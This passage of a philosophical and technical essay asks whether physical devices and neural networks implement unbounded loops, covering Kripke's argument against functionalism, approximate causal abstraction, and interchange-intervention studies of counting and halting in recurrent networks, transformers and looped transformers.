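Another position is that the device implements the unbounded loop under an idealisation, meaning that it would follow the loop on every input if it had enough memory and never broke down. The philosopher Saul Kripke attacked this idea in a long footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and in a lecture two years later. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, explains the book's main problem, which concerns people, with the example of someone who has only ever added numbers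 below 57. A sceptic asks what makes it true that this person meant addition by "plus" and not "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out the machine version of Kripke's argument from a transcript of his lecture. Kripke argued against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a program. His argument uses multiplication as its example and has three steps.

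A device with bounded storage cannot multiply every pair of numbers or find every pair's greatest common divisor. To prove this for greatest common divisors, suppose a device has k possible states and reads one number and then another. Among any k + 1 different first numbers, some two, x and y, leave it in the same state. If the second number is xy in both cases, the device gives the same answer twice, but the correct answers are x and y.

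Second, a Turing machine has unlimited storage, but it is an abstract object. Every physical version sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so its actual outputs also fit functions other than the intended one. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below N and 0 otherwise, where N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe.

Third, we cannot rule out the other functions by asking what the device would do if it did not malfunction, because a device malfunctions only relative to a program. When the 8-bit device returns 1 on (260,13), it fails as an implementation of the unbounded loop, but it works correctly as an implementation of the program that first takes remainders after division by 256. We usually overlook this because a computer has a designer who intended one of the programs. For a brain, or a device that fell from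 the sky, there is no such intention to appeal to. Burgess considers this the crucial point of the argument.

Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends Kripke's argument to ordinary computers and holds that it arises on several philosophical accounts of physical computation. He also denies that the argument is a weak form of scepticism, the kind that another source of evidence could answer.

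Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of physical computation can answer Kripke without circular reasoning. Another reply is that the device computes the simplest function that fits its outputs. According to Burgess, Kripke responds that nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a measure that depends on human judgement would itself need interpreting. Followers of David Lewis appeal instead to distinctions that are natural regardless of what humans think. Burgess finds this hard to believe but would like to know how Kripke would respond.

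The causal account has a more specific reply, because it compares mechanisms as well as outputs. A program for nultiplication must test whether its inputs are below N, so its causal model has a variable for the outcome of the test. If no part of the device corresponds to that variable, the device does not implement the program. This reply excludes every deviant program that needs an additional mechanism, but not the program that takes remainders, because the 8-bit device itself drops the ninth digit.

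### Approximate agreement

If exact agreement is too strict a requirement, we might say that the device implements the unbounded loop approximately. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) define how close a low-level model comes to a high-level one. The modeller chooses a distance measure on high-level outcomes. The error, α, is the largest distance, over all inputs and allowed interventions, between the device's outcome, translated into the program's terms, and the program's own outcome. An error of 0 means exact abstraction. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern maintain that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, and use a model of the El Niño climate pattern as their main example.

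The definition relaxes the requirement that outcomes be equal, but it does not apply directly to the unbounded loop. It assumes that variables have finitely many values and that the map from the device's states reaches every state of the program. The 8-bit device has too few states to meet the second assumption.

Even if we remove both assumptions, we learn little from the largest error. On (1,000,000, 1,000,000) the program returns 1,000,000 and the device, which keeps only the remainder, returns 64. The difference grows without limit for larger inputs. If we count each outcome as right or wrong, the worst error is 1, the same as for a device that is always wrong.

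Beckers and colleagues also define a version for probabilistic models that averages the error over inputs. If only one pair in a million includes a number above 255, the device's average error without interventions is at most 0.000001. But their definition still takes the worst case over interventions, so the modeller has to forbid interventions such as setting A_1 to 300. They justify leaving out rare cases by analogy with the ideal gas law, which physicists may apply only to gases in equilibrium.

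The approximate claim is probably true of the 8-bit device under such restrictions. But the loop on numbers up to 255 fits the device with no error within its range. If we chose programs only by smallest error, we would always choose the bounded one.

Geiger and colleagues discuss the same choice for a neural network that follows a simple circuit on every input but one. By their definition, the network implements a slightly different circuit that includes the mistake. They suggest that the simple circuit may still explain more, either because a larger system around the network tends to correct the mistake or because the simple circuit better predicts what the network will do next.

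Both reasons apply to the 8-bit device. Suppose a warning light comes on when an input needs a ninth bit, and other software then splits the number across two registers and starts again. This is evidence against the program that takes remainders, for which 260 is an ordinary input. It does not decide between the bounded and the unbounded loop, because the software that repeats the calculation also has limited memory, so the same choice arises for the larger system. The two loops also make the same predictions about everything the existing device can do, and can differ only about what would happen if somebody made the device larger.

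### Adding memory

On this view, the unbounded claim is about a rule that does not depend on the amount of memory. The device is limited because it runs out of memory, and with more memory it would continue in the same way. Unlike the claim that the device would work if nothing went wrong, this claim does not rely on the idea of a malfunction, and an engineer can test it.

Suppose the subtracting circuit consists of eight identical units in a row. Each unit takes one digit from each register and a borrowed digit from the unit on its right. It produces one digit of the answer and, if necessary, borrows from the unit on its left. The engineer adds a ninth digit to each register and a ninth unit of the same kind, and extends the comparison circuit in the same way. The device now returns 13 on (260,13) after subtracting 13 nineteen times.

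Other devices that gave the same answers up to 255 behave differently after the change. The lookup table needs 196,096 new entries to cover all pairs up to 511, and the old entries do not determine them. A device with a circuit that rejects numbers above 255 still rejects them. A device designed to discard all digits beyond the eighth still returns 1. Adding memory therefore shows whether the limit came from too little memory or from the rule itself, which no setting of the original registers could show.

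Kripke's defenders can object that the enlarged device is a new device, and that the engineer used the unbounded loop to decide how to build it. Someone else could have added a ninth digit that the subtracting circuit ignores and also called this adding memory. The best answer is that the eight units are copies of one another, which anyone can check without deciding what the device computes, so the ninth unit continues a physical pattern. This answer is incomplete because the leftmost unit has no neighbour to borrow from. The engineer has to change its connections, and the pattern of the other units does not fully determine how.

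The test is clearer when the memory is separate from the part that follows the rule. For example, a Turing machine's table of instructions does not include the length of the tape. If a physical version runs out of tape, the engineer can attach more without changing the rest of the machine.

Most computers are less simple because they find each memory cell by its address. A processor with 16-bit addresses can use 65,536 cells, and adding more makes no difference unless the engineer also changes the processor. With 64-bit addresses, the limit is about 18 billion billion cells, so "It would continue if we added memory" is true far beyond any test we could carry out, but eventually false. The instructions of a machine that moves along its tape one square at a time impose no such limit.

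It can also be unclear how much memory a device has. Rescorla points out, following Chalmers, that a "memory location" may be a fixed physical place or an address whose physical place changes. A computer that moves data to external disks when it runs short of memory, and prompts the user for another disk when they are full, has no definite memory limit of its own.

No series of enlargements can test every size. After the engineer adds a ninth and a tenth digit, the results still fit a program that changes its behaviour at some much larger number. But the engineer can look for a mechanism that would produce the change, such as a counter, a size test or a fixed address length. If there is none, the evidence for the unbounded rule is of the same kind as the evidence that a physical law holds in untried cases. This supports the conditional claim that the device would run the loop on larger numbers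 if it had more of the same memory. Nobody can test that claim by observing the 8-bit device alone, and even if it is true, the device lacks the infinitely many states that an exact match with the unbounded loop requires.

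## Tests on neural networks that repeat a step until a condition holds

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that control its calculations, until its answers are right. Nobody writes the program that results, so researchers have to work out how the network reaches its answers. Few have studied tasks in which the input determines the number of steps, and fewer have tested whether a change inside the network changes when it stops. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) did both in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, using small networks that must produce as many symbols as they were just given.

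### A task that requires counting

Each sequence begins with a start marker, some demonstration symbols and a trigger symbol. The network must then produce one response symbol for each demonstration symbol, followed by an end marker. Grant and colleagues used quantities from 1 to 20 but left 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test whether the networks could handle quantities they had not seen. In the multi-object version, there are three kinds of demonstration symbol, all different from the response symbol. In the same-object version, the demonstration and response symbols are the same.

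Some of the networks were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers. The same function computes each new state from the old state and the next symbol, so the repetition is built into the design. Training determines what the state records and when the network outputs the end marker.

Three programs could solve the task:

- **Up-down.** A variable Count rises by 1 for each demonstration symbol and falls by 1 for each response. The program stops when Count reaches 0 after the trigger.
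- **Up-up.** One variable counts demonstrations and another counts responses. The program stops when they are equal.
- **Recount.** The program keeps no running total. At every step it goes back over the whole sequence, adds 1 for each demonstration and subtracts 1 for each response, and stops when the sum is 0.

The first two programs also have a variable, Phase, that records whether the trigger has appeared. All three give the same output on every normal run, so only interventions can distinguish them.

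### Swapping part of a network's state

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces an internal state in the first run with the matching state from the second, and lets the first run continue. The researcher also sets the corresponding variable in the program to the value it has on the second input. If the network implements the program, the network and the program should now produce the same output.

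Suppose the first sequence has one demonstration, the trigger, and one response. Count is 0, so the end marker comes next. The second sequence has three demonstrations, so its Count is 3. If we copy that Count into the first run a single time, the up-down program produces three more responses before it halts.

The difficulty is finding which part of the state holds Count. In one network, two of the 20 numbers in the state rose and fell with the count, but swapping those two gave the right behaviour in only 40 per cent of trials.

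Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and others developed, looks for directions in the state instead of single numbers. Suppose a state has two numbers, and the network stores the count as their sum and the phase as their difference. The first run is at (5,1), with sum 6 and difference 4, and the second is at (2,0), with sum 2 and difference 2. Transferring only the count from the second run to the first requires sum 2 and difference 4, which is the state (3,−1). Copying the second run's first number into the first run gives (2,1), which changes both the sum and the difference.

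In general, the new state is

h_new = Q⁻¹(D Q h_source + (I − D) Q h_target)

Here h_target is the state in the first run and h_source the state in the second. The matrix Q rotates a state into new coordinates, D keeps the coordinates that stand for the variable and sets the others to 0, and I − D does the reverse. Researchers make many swaps, compare the network's output after each one with the program's, and adjust Q to reduce the difference, without changing the network's weights. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, saves computation by learning only the directions to be swapped.

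Grant and colleagues trained each rotation on 10,000 swaps and scored it on new ones. A swap counts as a success only if the network then gets right every remaining symbol that the program determines, including the end marker. They chose the two steps for each swap at random, so one rotation had to work throughout the sequence. The mapping therefore meets the requirement that a single rule apply across iterations. A rotation is also too simple to carry out the loop itself.

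These are the success rates for two standard kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs:

| Network and task | Up-down: Count | Up-down: Phase | Up-up: demonstrations | Up-up: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, multi-object | 95% | 94% | 48% | 42% |
| LSTM, multi-object | 99% | 99% | 54% | 54% |
| GRU, same-object | 37% | 37% | 25% | 40% |
| LSTM, same-object | 96% | 95% | 86% | 80% |

In the multi-object task, both kinds of network match the up-down program closely but not exactly. In the GRUs, swaps worked less well when the numbers were larger or further apart, which would not happen with a counter in an ordinary program. This may be because the networks saw small numbers more often in training, since counting to 15 also passes through the smaller numbers. The swaps used to train the rotation also contained more small numbers than large ones.

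The GRU that matched neither program on the same-object task seems to run a different loop. During the demonstrations, its state moves along a line. At the trigger, it jumps back to the start of a parallel line and moves in the same direction, at a speed that depends on the quantity. A program could do this by covering a distance of 20 in equal steps, such as 4 steps of 5 for 4 responses. Grant and colleagues tested that program with a rotation, and it scored only 58 per cent.

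### When two programs fit the same network

They then allowed any invertible linear map in place of the rotation, so the directions for different variables no longer had to be at right angles. For the same-object GRUs, the success rate rose to 99 per cent for both Count and Phase. But the two up-up variables also reached 97 and 98 per cent, so the success rates no longer distinguished the programs.

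These scores imply that the state keeps some record of the number of demonstrations. If it held only the difference between the two counts, it would be the same after three demonstrations and one response as after five demonstrations and three responses, and no map could recover the number of demonstrations, as the up-up test requires. But a network that counts down to 0 could keep this record without using it and still pass both tests, so a high score for the up-up variables is not evidence that the network stops by comparing two counts.

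This is a mild form of the triviality objection, because linear maps cannot make every program fit. The program with equal steps reached only 72 per cent on the multi-object GRU and 89 per cent on the same-object GRU.

Even the best results cover a limited set of interventions. Each trial changes one variable at one step, and each variable has its own separately trained map, so the tests do not set Count and Phase together under a single map, as an exact transformation requires. They also do not test holding Count fixed, an intervention that should make the up-down program respond forever. Grant and colleagues kept every altered Count at or below 20 and report no results for larger quantities. The four quantities missing from training lie inside that range. The evidence supports a loop that counts to 20, and extending the claim to larger counts would require either the idealisation about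 memory or tests on longer sequences.

### Transformers that count again at every step

A transformer has no state that passes from one symbol to the next in this way. It uses attention to draw on all the earlier symbols when it produces each new one. Grant and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the same tasks and replaced the first layer's entire state for the latest symbol. If that state contained a running total, the network should have stopped at a different point. In the multi-object task, it continued as before in 96 per cent of trials. A search for directions that hold Count succeeded in only 11 to 13 per cent of trials.

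The recount program fits much better. It counts each demonstration as +1 and each response as −1, and the sum is the number of responses remaining. Suppose a sequence has three demonstrations and two responses, so one response remains. If we replace the value of the latest response with that of a demonstration, the sum becomes 3 and three responses remain. Such swaps had the predicted effect in 80 per cent of trials. The rate rose to nearly 94 per cent in transformers trained with meaningless filler symbols, which prevented them from using a symbol's position to work out the quantity. In a transformer with one layer, changing the attention sum directly moved the end marker to the predicted place every time.

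Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer needs at least t attention layers to hold a running state after t steps. The proof assumes that the network must compute each state from the previous one, but a network can count by adding all the values at once. The swaps are therefore the main evidence against a running total in these transformers. Their loop includes both the network and its output, because each new symbol joins the sequence and the network runs again.

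### Repetition in speech and written reasoning

Swapping states can also change a network's stopping point merely by disrupting the network. In *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), researchers overwrote states at 128 consecutive positions in text-to-speech models asked to say an item k times. States from an unrelated item changed the number of repetitions 1.34 times as much as states from a run with a different k. In a control with the same k and the same length, 44.4 per cent of runs continued to the output limit. A narrower swap along one direction also failed in the model Llasa-8B, because states with the same count shifted the result about as much as states with a different count. The paper therefore draws no causal conclusion. Grant and colleagues' measure is less vulnerable to this problem, because a disrupted network would rarely stop at exactly the predicted place.

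Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can change these steps without searching for directions in the model's hidden states. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to write these steps for multiplication and for finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They replaced one intermediate value at random and checked whether the output matched a simulation with the new value. In one example, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. The model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the usual method would with that carry.

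The changes had the predicted effect less often in multiplication than in the grid problems. Shortcuts were the most common cause of failure. When one factor was 1, for instance, the model copied the other factor regardless of the altered carry.

Zhu and colleagues made these changes only in problems with four-digit numbers or 4-by-4 grids. The size of these problems determines the number of steps, so a different value should affect what the model writes but not where it stops. Changing a value in the subtraction program would also test halting. If somebody replaced a model's (4,8) with (6,8), the model should write three more pairs instead of one.

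### Networks that repeat a block of layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it gives an answer. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to follow links around a cycle of 16 nodes. The input lists the links in random order, and the network must report the node a given number of links after the start node. That number varies from 1 to 15, but the network always runs the same number of iterations.

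Successive nodes could be read from the states, usually about one more per iteration. A network with 16 iterations typically completed an eight-link walk by iteration 12. A network with four iterations followed several links in each, so one iteration need not correspond to one step of the program.

Sesodia and colleagues then copied states into one run from a second run that started at a different node. They used six-link walks in a network with eight iterations. In two of the three trained versions of the network, the first run always finished the second run's walk if they copied the state after the second iteration or later. In the third version, they had to copy it after the sixth iteration or later, when the walk may already have been over and the copied state may simply have contained the answer.

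A stricter test copied the state between runs with different chains. If the state held only the current node, the receiving run should have continued from that node along its own chain. It did so in only one of five copies, which suggests that the state also contains information about its original chain. All these swaps could change the answer but not the stopping point, and the researchers did not test more iterations than in training.

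In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran networks for longer. In one of their tasks, each symbol stands for a rearrangement of four objects, and at each position the network must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements up to that position. Each iteration extends the correct answers by a roughly constant number of positions. They also altered the state at one position partway through the run in two networks, which made the answers worse only at later positions.

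Zhang and colleagues trained some of their networks on a schedule of about eight iterations for 32 symbols. These networks got 69 per cent of the answers right after eight iterations and 97 per cent after sixteen, but only 78 per cent after 48, whereas a program that had halted would have kept its answers. On a public benchmark that requires a running sum of bits, two of four networks trained on 32 bits were almost always right on 128 bits, but all four failed on 256. The researchers set the number of iterations themselves, and their proposed stopping rule divides the input's length by the network's measured speed.

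### Networks that learn when to stop

Some looped networks have a halting gate, a small component that computes a probability of stopping from the state after each iteration. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained such networks, limited to six iterations, on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. A run stops when the cumulative probability of stopping passes a threshold. The gates assigned more stopping probability to later iterations for longer expressions, as we would expect if the input determined the number of steps.

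They also overrode the gate and read the answer after every iteration, which amounts to an intervention on the halting flag. One network was right on 75.4 per cent of expressions when its gate chose the stopping point, after 1.59 iterations on average, and on 76.1 per cent after all six. Stopping early therefore reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but the network still got about a quarter of the expressions wrong after all six iterations. A network trained without a gate was always right when it stopped once the leading answer was far enough ahead of the next, which took 1.26 iterations on average.

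Other studies also question how useful learned halting is. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports that a language model without a gate does better than a gated one of the same size when both run for the same number of iterations. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), the researchers set the number of iterations by hand to study the loop. They tested the learned selector separately and got a negative result. None of these findings shows whether a gate responds to a variable that tracks the loop's progress.

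Researchers could test this directly by copying the state after one iteration on a ten-operation expression into a run on a two-operation expression and checking whether the second run stops later. A non-exhaustive search found no such test. The necessary recordings are feasible, since *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) describes a method for saving hidden states and gate values at every iteration in several models. With the stopping rule that Popescu and colleagues use, researchers would also have to decide whether to copy the accumulated probability. It is a separate loop variable, because it depends on the gate's outputs at all earlier iterations and is stored outside the state that the layers pass on.
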